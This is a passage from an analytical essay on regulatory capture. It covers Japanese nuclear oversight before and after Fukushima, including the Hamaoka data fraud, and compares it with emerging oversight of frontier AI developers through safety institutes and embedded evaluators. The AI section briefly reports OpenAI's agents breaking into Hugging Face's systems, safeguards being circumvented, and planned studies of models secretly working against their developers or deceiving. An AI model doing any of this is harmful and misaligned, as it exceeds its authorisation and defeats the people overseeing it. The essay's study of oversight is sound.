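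In 2009 the group proposed a team from several departments to plan countermeasures, and the company rejected that too. One reason was that nobody could ask manufacturers to design anything until the society had settled the wave height, so the first postponement led to the next. Kazuhiko Yamashita, a senior manager who had opposed the measures, told prosecutors that there had been no particular scientific grounds for overruling the specialists. Masao Yoshida, who ran the department, later admitted he was almost an amateur on tsunamis.

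The group also had little access to its superiors. Its members seem to have had only two chances to discuss the danger with Muto, and its head encouraged subordinates to take up smoking so that they could talk to managers in the smoking room. Okuyama says this habit of settling matters informally in advance blurred responsibility and gave senior people's opinions too much weight. Informal talk within a company, as well as between a company and its regulator, can therefore distort safety decisions.

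NISA took no part in the decision of July 2008, and the evidence suggests that it did not know the figure until March 2011. This is the strongest reason to doubt that contact with the regulator caused the accident directly. But NISA still influenced the outcome. Its back-check convinced the engineers in the tsunami group, who took it seriously, that TEPCO had to act, but the back-check failed because NISA let the deadline slip.

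### Other plants under the same regulator

The earthquake and tsunami also hit three other nuclear plants on the same coast. NISA regulated all three, and none suffered a meltdown.

| Plant and operator | Height of the main site | Height of the tsunami | Power that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onagawa (Tohoku Electric) | 13.8 m, after the ground sank by a metre | about 13 m | one of five grid lines, and some diesel generators |
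| Tokai Daini (Japan Atomic Power) | 8 m | about 5.4 m | two of three diesel generators |
| Fukushima Daini (TEPCO) | 12 m | 7–8 m, higher in places | one grid line |
| Fukushima Daiichi, reactors 1–4 (TEPCO) | 10 m | about 14 m | batteries at reactor 3 only |

Onagawa was the nuclear plant closest to the earthquake, and the tsunami there was almost as high as the one at Fukushima Daiichi. The plant survived mainly because Tohoku Electric had chosen a high site decades earlier, though no regulator had demanded it and the company assumed a tsunami of only about 3 metres in its application. One of its engineers, Yanosuke Hirai, had argued for the height with the tsunami of 869 in mind.

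Japan Atomic Power took its precautions at Tokai Daini much later. After Ibaraki Prefecture published a higher tsunami forecast in 2007, the company raised the wall around the seawater pumps that cooled its diesel generators. Workers had not finished sealing one section when the tsunami came, and the water disabled one pump and its generator. The other two generators kept running after the plant lost its grid supply.

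TEPCO and Japan Atomic Power had the same information. On 23 July 2008, Takao told tsunami specialists from Japan Atomic Power, Tohoku Electric and a government research agency that TEPCO was preparing to use the official earthquake forecast in its planning. Muto postponed the matter eight days later. That December, Japan Atomic Power approved watertight doors and barriers for the buildings at Tokai Daini that housed essential safety equipment. It completed the work in September 2009 for 33 million yen, roughly $350,000 at the time. TEPCO owned shares in Japan Atomic Power and had seconded engineers to it.

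The tsunami did not reach those buildings, so the new doors did not save Tokai Daini. But they are evidence that a smaller company under the same regulator could afford to waterproof its buildings, and could do so within months without an order.

At Fukushima Daini, which TEPCO also ran, the surviving grid line made the crisis much easier to manage. The government's committee found that the staff there also checked that a new way of injecting water worked before giving up the old one. At reactor 3 of Fukushima Daiichi, staff shut down one cooling system without a replacement ready, and no water entered the reactor for more than six hours. The committee called the response at Daiichi inappropriate, even allowing for the worse conditions there.

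The same regulator oversaw all four plants, so its leniency alone did not produce a meltdown. The plants fared differently because of their operators' choices, the height of the ground and the size of the wave. But the commission attributed the escape of Onagawa and Tokai Daini to a "lucky coincidence", because it thought that neither had prepared properly for a tsunami. A 14-metre wave at Tokai Daini would have risen well above its site. Four plants are too few to separate prudence from luck, and the comparison doesn't show that regulation was unimportant. A lenient regulator lets each company set its own margin of safety, so the public depends on the least careful one. NISA could have required every plant to do what Japan Atomic Power did at Tokai Daini.

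### Whether stricter rules would have saved the plant

The courts have examined this question in the most detail. Thousands of evacuees and residents sued TEPCO and the state. Under Japan's nuclear compensation law, TEPCO must pay for nuclear damage whether or not it was at fault. The state is liable only if the minister unlawfully failed to use regulatory powers and using them would have prevented the harm.

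In September 2020, the Sendai High Court found the state liable. It held that TEPCO and the ministry could have foreseen a tsunami higher than the site by the end of 2002, because that year's official forecast put the chance of a great tsunami earthquake in a given part of the trench at about 6% over 30 years. It ruled that the ministry's failure to order action had become unlawful by the end of 2006. Because the defendants had done nothing for years, the court shifted the burden of proof to them, and they had not shown that a seawall or watertight rooms would have failed. The court made the state jointly liable for the full damages, reasoning that the government had promoted nuclear power and licensed the plant.

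The Supreme Court overturned this on 17 June 2022, ruling 3–1 on four cases together. According to JAIF, a Japanese nuclear industry association, the high courts had ruled against the state in three of the four. The majority reasoned that the minister would probably have ordered a seawall designed for the forecast tsunami. The real one was much larger and came over the eastern side of the site, where such a wall would not have stopped it, so the majority concluded that the accident would probably have happened anyway. Mamoru Miura, the dissenting justice, thought that the minister could also have required watertight buildings and that these would have prevented the accident.

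The legal scholar Kenji Ishio, in *福島第一原発事故における組織責任の考え方について* (2022), criticised the majority for deciding for itself which measure the state would have chosen, when it could have sent the case back for more evidence. Ishio also argued that the appeal had narrowed the dispute so far that it left out the central issue, the mutual dependence of TEPCO and the state that the parliament's inquiry had described.

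Ishio's criticism matters for the causal claim because the majority tested only one hypothetical order, a seawall based on one forecast. It did not ask what a regulator would have required if it had spent the previous two decades insisting on protection against long blackouts and severe accidents. Such a regulator might have wanted several inexpensive measures rather than one large wall. In 2017 the Maebashi District Court found that raising the generators' air intakes would have prevented the accident, as would placing generators and switchgear on higher ground with a cable to the cooling system.

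Okuyama makes a similar argument with probabilities. Once a tsunami rose above the site, core damage was almost certain. Watertight doors, portable power supplies, spare pump motors and training might have cut that chance to one in ten or even one in a hundred, for tens of millions to a few billion yen. Nobody can verify these reductions, and workers would still have faced debris, aftershocks and radiation. Not every stricter rule would have helped, since a blackout rule that relied on batteries, for example, could have failed. But a regulator that required several independent safeguards would probably have prevented at least some of the core damage.

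### What the courts have decided since

Lower courts have followed the Supreme Court. In March 2023 the Sendai High Court reversed a judgment against the state. It also raised the total compensation TEPCO owed 1,417 plaintiffs to about 327 million yen, according to the court's summary. The Osaka High Court also ruled for the state in December 2024, Jiji Press reported. It found that a tsunami of about 15.7 metres was foreseeable, but that seawater would probably have flooded the site even if the state had ordered precautions.

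The Supreme Court dismissed appeals by nine more groups on 22 January 2026, according to *The State of Fukushima's Recovery 15 Years after 3/11*. In August, 176 evacuees settled with TEPCO and dropped their claims against the state. The Japan Times' *Evacuees from Fukushima nuclear meltdown reach settlement with Tepco* (2026) quotes the group's head, Seiichi Nakate, as saying that they could not endure more exhaustion. In the most recent large ruling, on 16 October 2026, the Sendai High Court rejected claims against the state by residents of Tsushima, a district still almost entirely closed to habitation. The residents plan to appeal, according to *Shimbun Akahata*, the Japanese Communist Party's newspaper.

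The cases against the executives depended on whether they could have foreseen the disaster. Court-appointed lawyers prosecuted Muto, the former vice-president Ichiro Takekuro and the former chairman Tsunehisa Katsumata for professional negligence, arguing that they should have shut down the plant. A Tokyo court acquitted all three in 2019. Katsumata died in 2024, and the Supreme Court made the other two acquittals final in March 2025.

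Shareholders also sued five former executives, asking them to pay TEPCO more than 23 trillion yen, according to Nuclear Engineering International. In 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered four of them to pay 13 trillion yen. On 6 June 2025 the Tokyo High Court overturned the order, holding that the executives could not reasonably have predicted the tsunami.

None of these courts ruled on whether TEPCO had captured its regulators. A criminal court needs proof against a particular person, and a compensation court decides whether using a particular legal power would have prevented the plaintiff's injury. A captured regulator could still win a compensation case if the precaution it neglected might not have worked. The rulings are therefore good evidence against a confident claim that a seawall order would have prevented the accident at Fukushima Daiichi, but weak evidence about the relationship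 between NISA and TEPCO.

### How much contact explains

Close contact probably made Japanese oversight more lenient, most clearly in the rules on blackouts and severe accidents. The evidence does not establish that it was the main cause, because national policy, a shortage of experts and officials' fear of losing lawsuits also contributed.

Lenient regulation, whatever its causes, allowed TEPCO's managers to ignore their own specialists. The managers' decision left the plant exposed, while other companies with the same freedom made better decisions. A strict regulator would probably have reduced the damage, but no one can show that it would have prevented the accident.

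## Japan's new regulator and the limits it placed on contact with operators

In September 2012 Japan replaced NISA and the NSC with a single new body, the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA). The NRA kept talking to operators, but it held the main discussions in public and promised to record the smaller ones. Its history is the best available test of whether a regulator can stay in dialogue with companies without being captured, though an imperfect one, because public anger after the accident would probably have made any new regulator stricter for a while.

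### What the inquiry recommended and what Japan enacted

The Diet passed the law creating the NRA on 20 June 2012, about two weeks before NAIIC delivered its report. The commission's recommendations therefore came too late to shape the text, although the law required the government to review the NRA's design within three years in light of them.

| What NAIIC recommended | What Japan did |
|---|---|
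| A regulator independent of operators, promoting ministries and politics | Enacted: a commission with its own legal powers, attached to the Ministry of the Environment |
| Commissioners whom the Diet selects with outside advice | Diluted: the prime minister appoints them and both houses consent |
| Published minutes of every meeting with operators and promoting bodies | Enacted for operators, often as summaries; promoting ministries left out until after a leak in 2022 |
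| A no-return rule without exception | Diluted: exceptions possible for the first five years |
| Rules for back-fitting old reactors and deciding when to close them | Enacted, but the Diet loosened the limit on reactor lifetimes in 2023 |
| A permanent Diet committee to supervise the regulator | Diluted: a special committee, which is not permanent |

The NRA has five commissioners, who exercise their powers independently, and a secretariat that does the daily work. The minister responsible for promoting nuclear power no longer has authority over the officials who inspect the plants.

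Although the regulator was new, most of its secretariat's first staff came from NISA. The no-return rule bars them from going back to ministries that promote nuclear power, so they have less reason to please a former employer. But the rule cannot remove the outlook they bring with them. It also doesn't stop METI officials from moving in, and in 2022 officials who had started their careers in that ministry took the secretariat's three most senior posts.

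The lower house of the Diet created a special committee on nuclear issues in 2013, and by 2026 it also covered reconstruction after the earthquake. Its members can question the NRA's chairman in public, which gives the Diet some of the supervision NAIIC wanted, though the committee does not work on nuclear regulation alone.

### How the regulator and the companies now meet

A company that wants to restart a reactor must show that it meets the safety standards the NRA introduced in July 2013. The main arguments take place in review meetings, which anyone can watch online, and the NRA publishes verbatim minutes. The minutes of a September 2023 meeting with Chubu Electric Power, for instance, list the commissioner in charge, seven secretariat officials and the company's engineers by name and rank, down to the most junior.

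Between these meetings, officials hold smaller ones with the company, closed to the public, to check facts and go through documents. At least two officials must be present, and the NRA publishes the attendees' names, a summary and the papers the company handed over. These smaller meetings most closely resemble the informal contact of the old system, and a published summary may leave out hints that officials gave.

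The commissioners have also met regularly with the heads of the power companies since October 2014, in formal commission sessions with published minutes. According to the NRA's minutes, Chubu Electric's president, Kingo Hayashi, thanked the commissioners in April 2021 for agreeing to the company's request for such a meeting.

The NRA keeps some matters closed, including plant security and commercial secrets. Its internal discussions are also less open than its dealings with companies. Suzuki's *Creating the "shape of this country"*, the conclusion of the ten-year investigation, cites press reports that NRA members settled their policy on volcanic ash at Kansai Electric's plants in private with their officials before the public session. If the reports are true, the NRA broke its promise of openness, but they are weak evidence of capture because they don't include any claim that the company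 was present.

In an earlier lapse in January 2013, a senior NRA official met managers of Japan Atomic Power alone and gave them the draft of an expert report on geological faults at their Tsuruga plant before it was published. The NRA disclosed the leak and removed the official within about two weeks. The new rules had not prevented this old habit, but the NRA treated it as misconduct.

### Evidence of resistance to capture

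In *Japan's Nuclear Disaster and the Politics of Safety Governance* (2023), the political scientist Florentine Koppenborg makes the fullest case that the reform worked. She argues that the NRA resisted capture and imposed safety regulation from above, which raised the cost of nuclear power and made it harder for the government and the utilities to carry out their plans. Stricter emergency planning also gave more communities a stake in nearby plants, and lawsuits against restarts added to the costs. In her account, a fairly small administrative reform divided a previously united nuclear establishment.

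The clearest evidence for her view is that the NRA enforced a deadline even when it meant shutting down reactors. The new standards required each plant to build a backup facility from which staff could keep a reactor cool after a terrorist attack. NISA had kept American precautions against such attacks to itself. In 2019 several utilities told the NRA that they would finish late. The NRA refused to extend the deadline, and Kyushu Electric, which missed it, had to shut down both working reactors at its Sendai plant in 2020. NISA, by contrast, had let TEPCO's back-check deadline slip.

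The NRA has also been firm with TEPCO. In 2021 it barred the company from operating its Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant because of serious security failures, and kept the ban in place for more than two and a half years.

The NRA refused to allow a restart at Tsuruga. Japan Atomic Power, whose precautions at Tokai Daini had been much better than TEPCO's, applied in 2015 to restart Tsuruga's reactor 2. The standards forbid important safety buildings above a fault that could move, so the case depended on the age of the rock layers and faults under the site. In 2020 NRA staff noticed that the company had rewritten its descriptions of rock samples from boreholes. The NRA opened an inspection and in October 2022 rated the violation at severity level III, according to the minutes of its meeting with the company's president that December. More errors in the application followed, and by April 2023 the commission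 was discussing how the review should continue. In November 2024 it rejected the application, the first refusal under the new standards, because the company had not ruled out an active fault under the reactor.

The NRA's refusal of Japan Atomic Power's application is consistent with a regulator that puts the burden of proof on applicants. It is weaker evidence that the NRA would reject a competent applicant, because the company had damaged its own case. The NRA has refused only one application in more than a decade, but that count understates the effect of its rules, because many companies closed old reactors rather than pay for the upgrades. Japan had 54 reactors before the accident. By September 2026, 15 had resumed operation, according to World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026).

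### The undisclosed contacts of 2022

The 2012 reform limited a reactor's life to 40 years, with one possible extension of up to 20 years if the NRA approved. Utilities objected that the limit counted time when reactors stood idle for safety reviews, and asked for that time to be excluded. In 2020 the NRA took the position that its job was to check whether an ageing reactor was still safe, and that the length of a reactor's operating life was a question of energy policy on which it should give no opinion. Shinsuke Yamanaka, who became chairman in 2022, repeated this position at a press conference that October.

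In December 2022 the Citizens' Nuclear Information Center, a Japanese group that opposes nuclear power, published leaked documents on how the change was taking shape. The NRA's secretariat then confirmed that its officials had met staff of METI's energy agency at least seven times since late July. They had discussed moving the lifetime limit from the law the NRA administers to one METI administers, and had kept no minutes. The commissioners did not instruct the secretariat to start work on the subject until 5 October.

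No rule required the NRA to keep minutes of the meetings. It had promised to record its contacts with the companies it regulated, but NAIIC had also asked for minutes of meetings with the bodies that promote nuclear power, and these meetings were with such a body. Yamanaka maintained that they had not compromised the NRA's independence, and the NRA extended its disclosure rules to ministries that promote nuclear power.

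In February 2023 the commission approved the new arrangement by four votes to one, although it usually decides by consensus. Akira Ishiwatari, the geologist in charge of earthquake reviews, dissented, saying that no new scientific finding justified the change and that it did not make reactors safer. The Diet passed the law that May. Since it took full effect in 2025, utilities can add the time a reactor spent under NRA review to the former maximum of 60 years.

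The change is defensible, because a reactor's condition matters more than its age and the NRA now has to assess ageing reactors at 30 years and at least every ten years after that. But the 40-year limit had been the Diet's own standard, so the contacts are evidence that the ministry promoting nuclear power could still shape a rule in private with the regulator's staff. They are weaker evidence of capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense, because the elected government had its own reasons for wanting the longer reactor lifetimes that the industry wanted.

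### The industry's complaint

Power companies and some experts say that the NRA's independence has turned into isolation. Suzuki borrows a term from Tsuyoshi Shiina, a staff member of the parliamentary inquiry, to describe the NRA's method as "homework", in which the regulator sets the assignment, the operator completes it, and everyone treats a pass mark as proof of safety. George Apostolakis, a former commissioner of the American NRC, told the investigation that the NRA had cut itself off to prove its independence, and that its expensive demands were "really killing the industry".

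Suzuki's deeper objection is about safety rather than cost. If the regulator sets every requirement, it must foresee every hazard, and a company that has met the requirements has no reason to look for other hazards. Executives told the investigation that neither companies nor the NRA saw a need for further improvement once a plant had met the requirements. An operator can hardly ask in a public meeting for a rule to change for business reasons, even a rule that makes little sense, because most viewers distrust the company. Suzuki fears that Japan has replaced the old safety myth with a new one, in which "the world's most stringent" rules guarantee safety. He would prefer that the regulator set goals, let companies find their own ways to meet them, and keep up a continuing dialogue with them, as Japan's financial regulator does with banks.

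Shunichi Tanaka, the NRA's first chairman, defended the open format. He said that people would become suspicious if regulators met operators behind closed doors, and that operators speaking in front of the public "couldn't say anything peculiar". If the discussions became empty routine, viewers would notice. The NRA's commissioners also regularly meet the heads of the utilities, so the agency is less isolated than the complaint suggests.

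The NRA examined the problem in 2020, with a panel of outside experts that questioned the utilities about improving safety. The minutes of the panel's fifth meeting record frank doubts about both sides. Tadahiro Katsuta, a professor at Meiji University, suspected that the regulator wanted to find gaps in safety while the operators preferred not to. Nobuhiko Ban, a commissioner, asked what reason a company had to look for a weakness it would then have to disclose. Toru Ogino, the head of the secretariat, said that talks with companies tended to narrow to arguments about clauses of the reactor law. Ogino thought wider conversations might help but might also be dangerous.

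Toyoshi Fuketa, the chairman at the time, thought that finding a gap was only half the problem, because organisations had known about large risks and given them too little priority. He also admitted that officials at the regulator may be tempted to hope that a known gap will not cause trouble during their two years in the post. That hope can make an official lenient even without a friendship with a company.

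Reviews have been slow. Chubu Electric applied to restart a reactor at its Hamaoka plant in 2014 and was still waiting at the end of 2025. The NRA's demands caused part of the delay, and applicants caused part of it, for example through the false and faulty records at Tsuruga. Other critics think the NRA has begun to yield. In June 2026 a Communist member of the Diet's upper house accused it of speeding up reviews and relaxing rules in response to the industry, according to the party's newspaper, *Shimbun Akahata*.

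### Falsified earthquake data at Hamaoka

The Hamaoka nuclear plant is on the Pacific coast, in an area where seismologists expect a very large earthquake, and all its reactors shut down in 2011 at the government's request. Its operator, Chubu Electric, needed the NRA to accept its estimate of the strongest shaking the site might experience, because every other seismic calculation for the plant starts from that figure.

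The company told the NRA at a review meeting in 2019 that it would simulate 20 earthquake waves under different conditions and use the one closest to their average. It had in fact first chosen the wave it wanted, then selected 19 others that made it look average. A committee of outside lawyers found improper practices in at least 208 of the 225 assessments under suspicion, according to Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026).

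Suppose, for example, that simulations give shaking between 800 and 1,200 gal, with an average of 1,000. The company picks a wave of 850 gal as its representative wave. It then runs simulations until it has 19 more waves that average about 850, and discards the rest. The 20 waves it submits are all genuine results of the method, and the representative wave is the closest to their average. An expert who examines only those 20 will find nothing wrong, yet the estimate is 15% too low. To catch this, the regulator would have to see the discarded simulations or run its own.

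Nuclear Engineering International's *Hamaoka safety review suspended* reports that in 2023 the NRA judged the Hamaoka plant's estimated ground motion "generally appropriate". Employees of the plant's operator had raised concerns in 2019 and 2021, but senior management dismissed them.

An outside whistleblower reported Chubu Electric's fraud to the NRA in February 2025 through the reporting system under the reactor law. Officials questioned the company repeatedly from May, and it admitted the fraud in December. The NRA normally publishes its dealings with utilities but withheld these to protect the whistleblower and investigate carefully, according to Jiji Press' *Chubu Electric's Data Cherry-Picking Discovered via Whistleblowing*. Chubu Electric made the matter public on 5 January 2026, and the NRA suspended the review.

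The secrecy had a good reason, but the slow questioning also gave Chubu Electric time. The company overwrote some of its data after the interviews began. "We suspect there was a cover-up," Yamanaka told reporters in July (Jiji Press, *Chubu Electric Suspected of N-Plant Data Fraud Cover-Up*, 2026). An early unannounced inspection might have preserved more evidence. Kamisawa (2026) points out in *Origin and Motivation of Data Fabrication of Design Basis Seismic Ground Motion* that Chubu Electric's own report of March 2026 relied on interviews and whatever material remained.

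This was deception rather than capture. The NRA did not come to share the company's interest, and it acted against the company once it had evidence. But it depended on the company for information as much as NISA had depended on TEPCO. Public meetings and verbatim minutes let outsiders watch the regulator, and they recorded the company's false account of its method. They could not expose simulations that never left the company's computers. At Tsuruga, by contrast, the NRA already held the earlier version of the borehole records and could compare it with the later one.

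The lawyers' findings give some support to the industry's complaint about slow reviews. Jiji Press reported that from 2017 executives scolded staff for falling behind schedule, and the lawyers thought this had encouraged staff to withhold anything the NRA might question. They did not find that executives had ordered the fraud. The long review may have prolonged the deception but did not start it, because the falsification began by about 2012, before Chubu Electric had applied for review and before the new standards existed.

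In September 2026 Chubu Electric's president and chairman resigned, and the company withdrew its applications, so the NRA no longer had any to reject. It was the first time that misconduct had ended a review. On 27 October the Shizuoka District Court dismissed a suit that residents had brought in 2011 to keep the reactors closed, reasoning that a restart was no longer in prospect. Fifteen years of litigation had not uncovered the selected data either. The court criticised Chubu Electric for obtaining the NRA's assessment, in effect, by fraud, and made the company pay half the costs, Jiji Press reported. The residents plan to appeal.

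In November METI, rather than the NRA, ordered Chubu Electric to reform its management, and the company submitted its plan on the 26th. It intends to apply again to restart the reactors, according to The Straits Times' *Japan's top Chubu execs to resign, application to restart nuclear reactors withdrawn*. *Shimbun Akahata* reported that the NRA's secretariat apologised in the Diet on 3 December after an opposition member accused it of using AI to alter documents about Hamaoka that it was supplying to a legislator.

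Yamanaka is considering a rule that would make companies keep important data traceable. On 24 November, a member of the Diet's special committee asked that the NRA also check results with its own analyses. The member cited the lawyers' report, according to which Chubu Electric had feared the regulator's independent analysis most. *Shimbun Akahata* reported that Yamanaka refused.

Independent analysis would require money and scarce specialists, and the NRA could not repeat every calculation in a restart application. But traceable data are still records that the company keeps, and Chubu Electric overwrote such records while under investigation. If the NRA reran even a few important calculations without saying in advance which ones, a company could no longer assume that a plausible selection would pass.

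## Ongoing dialogue between AI developers and their overseers

Japan's nuclear regulators had legal powers over the companies they met, whether or not they used those powers. Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, mostly talk to outsiders who have none. Government institutes test the developers' models by agreement, and since October 2026 private organisations have begun placing staff inside the companies for weeks or months at a time. Several researchers want a regulator that watches developers continuously and relies on its own judgement, much as nuclear and bank regulators do.

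### Proposals for supervising developers

In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills argues for supervision, which combines wide access to a company's internal information with discretion over how to act on it. Wills takes the model from banking, where supervisors can read internal documents, interview employees at any level and ask for changes when something worries them. A law would first forbid certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submits to supervision. Supervisors would at first mostly collect reports and spread good safety practices among developers. If they found serious risks, they could delay a release, require changes or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence.

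Wills prefers discretion to rules because the technology changes too fast for rules to keep up and the worst dangers are still speculative. A supervisor could also learn about capabilities that a developer has not announced, and about how the company uses its own models.

Wills lists capture among the proposal's drawbacks because supervisors may defer too much to the industry, especially if companies pay far more than the government. Wills calls this a weak form of capture, but the harm could still be serious when supervisors are there to prevent a catastrophe. Wills hopes that the chance to serve the public and make real decisions will attract people despite lower government pay, and concludes that none of the drawbacks defeats the proposal.

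Wills also sees a benefit in companies knowing that openness can earn them lighter oversight. This exchange encourages both cooperation and capture. A developer that reports a flaw and fixes it deserves lighter oversight. But a developer can also hand over many harmless documents and expect the same reward, and supervisors who value receiving documents have a reason to grant it.

A more intensive version would assign a permanent team to each developer, as the Federal Reserve did in 2014 with 15 to 20 staff for each of the eight largest bank holding companies. Supporters argue that the most serious risks may arise before a release, while a developer is using its strongest model to build the next one, so inspectors who come only at release time would miss them. The cost is bearable because so few companies work at the frontier. Supporters admit that this version makes capture more likely, because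 the team has wide discretion and has to promise confidentiality. They reasonably answer the worry that companies will hide things by pointing out that every other kind of regulator sees even less. Better access does not prevent capture, though, because even a team with full access can choose not to act on what it finds.

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends that regulation start with broad legal principles, for example that frontier systems should be safe and secure. Regulators and independent third parties would closely oversee how developers comply, while governments urgently built up their own expertise. More specific rules would follow as knowledge improved. The recommendation depends on seven stated assumptions, including that developers' incentives do not match the public interest, that regulators have limited expertise and access to information,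 and that regulators are nevertheless better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. Schuett and colleagues accept that a regime with more rules might be preferable if these assumptions are wrong.

The first two of these assumptions also describe conditions that favour capture, so the proposal depends heavily on the third. Japan's experience supports it only in part, because a regulator that judges better than it writes rules can still judge badly. The NRA detected the altered borehole records at Tsuruga, where it already held an earlier version. At Hamaoka, it judged the earthquake estimate "generally appropriate" although the company had chosen the data to fit.

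Buhl and colleagues argue that a safety case regime could be either more or less vulnerable to capture than fixed rules. An industry may find it easier to lobby while a government is writing rules than to influence the review of a particular case. But reviewing a case depends on subjective judgement, which leaves room for undue favours. Regulators who never have to specify good practice may also fail to develop their own expertise and come to rely on the industry's.

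They suggest that regulators could publish guidance on how they review safety cases, explain individual decisions and let others audit them. They also describe a cautious first step, in which developers would have to submit safety cases but the regulator could not block a release. This would give officials experience, but they would spend their first years only able to make requests of developers, and they might keep the habits they formed during that period.

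A safety case can also fail without anyone favouring the company. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that most work on AI safety cases argues for a model's safety only after the developer has built it, and relies on the developer finding nothing wrong in tests. They point out that aircraft engineers justify a plane's safety by the decisions they made throughout its design, not by saying that it didn't crash when they tested it. Without that history, a safety case can turn into "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what the company had already decided. If reviewers accept such cases for long enough, an outsider will find it hard to tell whether they do so out of habit or because the company has captured them.

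### What governments can demand now

The British and American governments set up AI safety institutes that test models under voluntary agreements. According to FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*, the American institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to test their models before and after release. In 2024 the two institutes jointly tested an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Among other results, they reported that attempts to get round its safeguards could make the model give answers it should have withheld. The British institute is now called the AI Security Institute, and the American one is called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

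In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), an organisation that campaigns on AI risk, OpenAI said it had worked with both institutes and with private testers. It gave testers early versions and final release candidates of its o3 model, and reported their findings in its own documentation "where possible and relevant". Under voluntary terms like these, a developer can decline a test or release a model whatever the result. The institutes can publish what they find, and their best protection against a refusal is that it would make the developer look bad.

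The European Union has gone further. Its AI Act, as Schuett and colleagues summarise it, requires developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The office is a regulator in the full sense, because it is part of the European Commission, which the Act empowers to demand information and impose fines. Guidelines that the Commission published in July 2025 also encourage developers to cooperate closely and informally with the office while they train such models. This resembles the early engagement that British nuclear regulators offer, and carries the same danger that a company will mistake friendly advice for approval. The office at least has legal powers it can use if informal cooperation fails.

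In the United States, the main commitments are voluntary. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in September 2026, companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported on 3 December that six of them had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. The auditors will be independent in some sense, but the companies they audit will hire them.

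One proposal in Congress, the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they would be the nearest American equivalent to resident nuclear inspectors. The bill is still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start, according to a December 2026 article in Transformer, "The strongest AI bills yet".

### Private assessors at Anthropic

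The closest contact in late 2026 is between developers and private organisations. An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator who works inside an AI company with continuing access to its systems. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give such access to a team from METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic said it wanted to be publicly accountable but could not publish everything relevant to safety, since some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. The evaluators would see the information and report their conclusions.

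NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, describes the terms of METR's access. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can dispute these publicly without revealing the redacted information.

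Other evaluators get much less access. Anthropic plans three levels, and evaluators at the lowest carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is at this level while it reviews a chapter of one of Anthropic's risk reports. The company has said it would consider giving SecureBio wider rights afterwards. Even a principled assessor in that position has a reason to be agreeable, because the company alone decides whether it moves up.

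Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic compared the arrangement to that of resident bank examiners but conceded that the parallel was imperfect. Bank examiners are there by law, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation and cannot order the company to do anything. Boero also describes a barrier between the embedded team and the rest of METR, because of fears that secrets would leak to other companies. Such a barrier also limits how much METR's other staff can question the team's judgement if the team grows too close to Anthropic.

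The first results show how much redaction can matter. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a wider right than the narrow one it had announced in October. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could speed up other developers. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

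Readers know that they are missing most of the best evidence, but they cannot check whether it supports the conclusions. Anthropic's explanation is plausible, since competitors would want a method for doing research faster. But it also means that the closer the evidence comes to the most worrying development, the stronger the commercial reason to hide it.

Redactions need not be extensive. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR stated that no company had removed anything important to the report's conclusions, except where noted.

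METR has also shown how to leave a record of a dialogue. After reviewing part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it updated its review to reflect changes that Anthropic planned to make. METR (2026) published both versions, with an appendix on the review process and the differences between them. By contrast, the bank examiners whom GAO audited had deleted their drafts, so nobody could tell why proposed criticisms had disappeared.

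### Private assessors at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents running at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated, but had only six days on site over three visits, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. In September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access".

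OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, named four assessors. Apollo Research will study whether models could secretly work against their developers. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its successes. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will review the tests OpenAI uses to detect problems such as deception. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor training. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, which makes its work closer to consulting than to oversight.

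Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives unusually detailed terms for a six-week pilot starting in early December. OpenAI covers the computing costs but pays Transluce nothing. It approves the staff who take part and decides on each request for more access. It can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce states that this arrangement is not comparable to employee-like access.

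If OpenAI refuses a request, Transluce can tell the public what it asked for, what OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions. It can also take disagreements to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will receive all the findings unredacted. This matters most for the internal models, because nobody outside OpenAI's governance will learn what Transluce finds about them.

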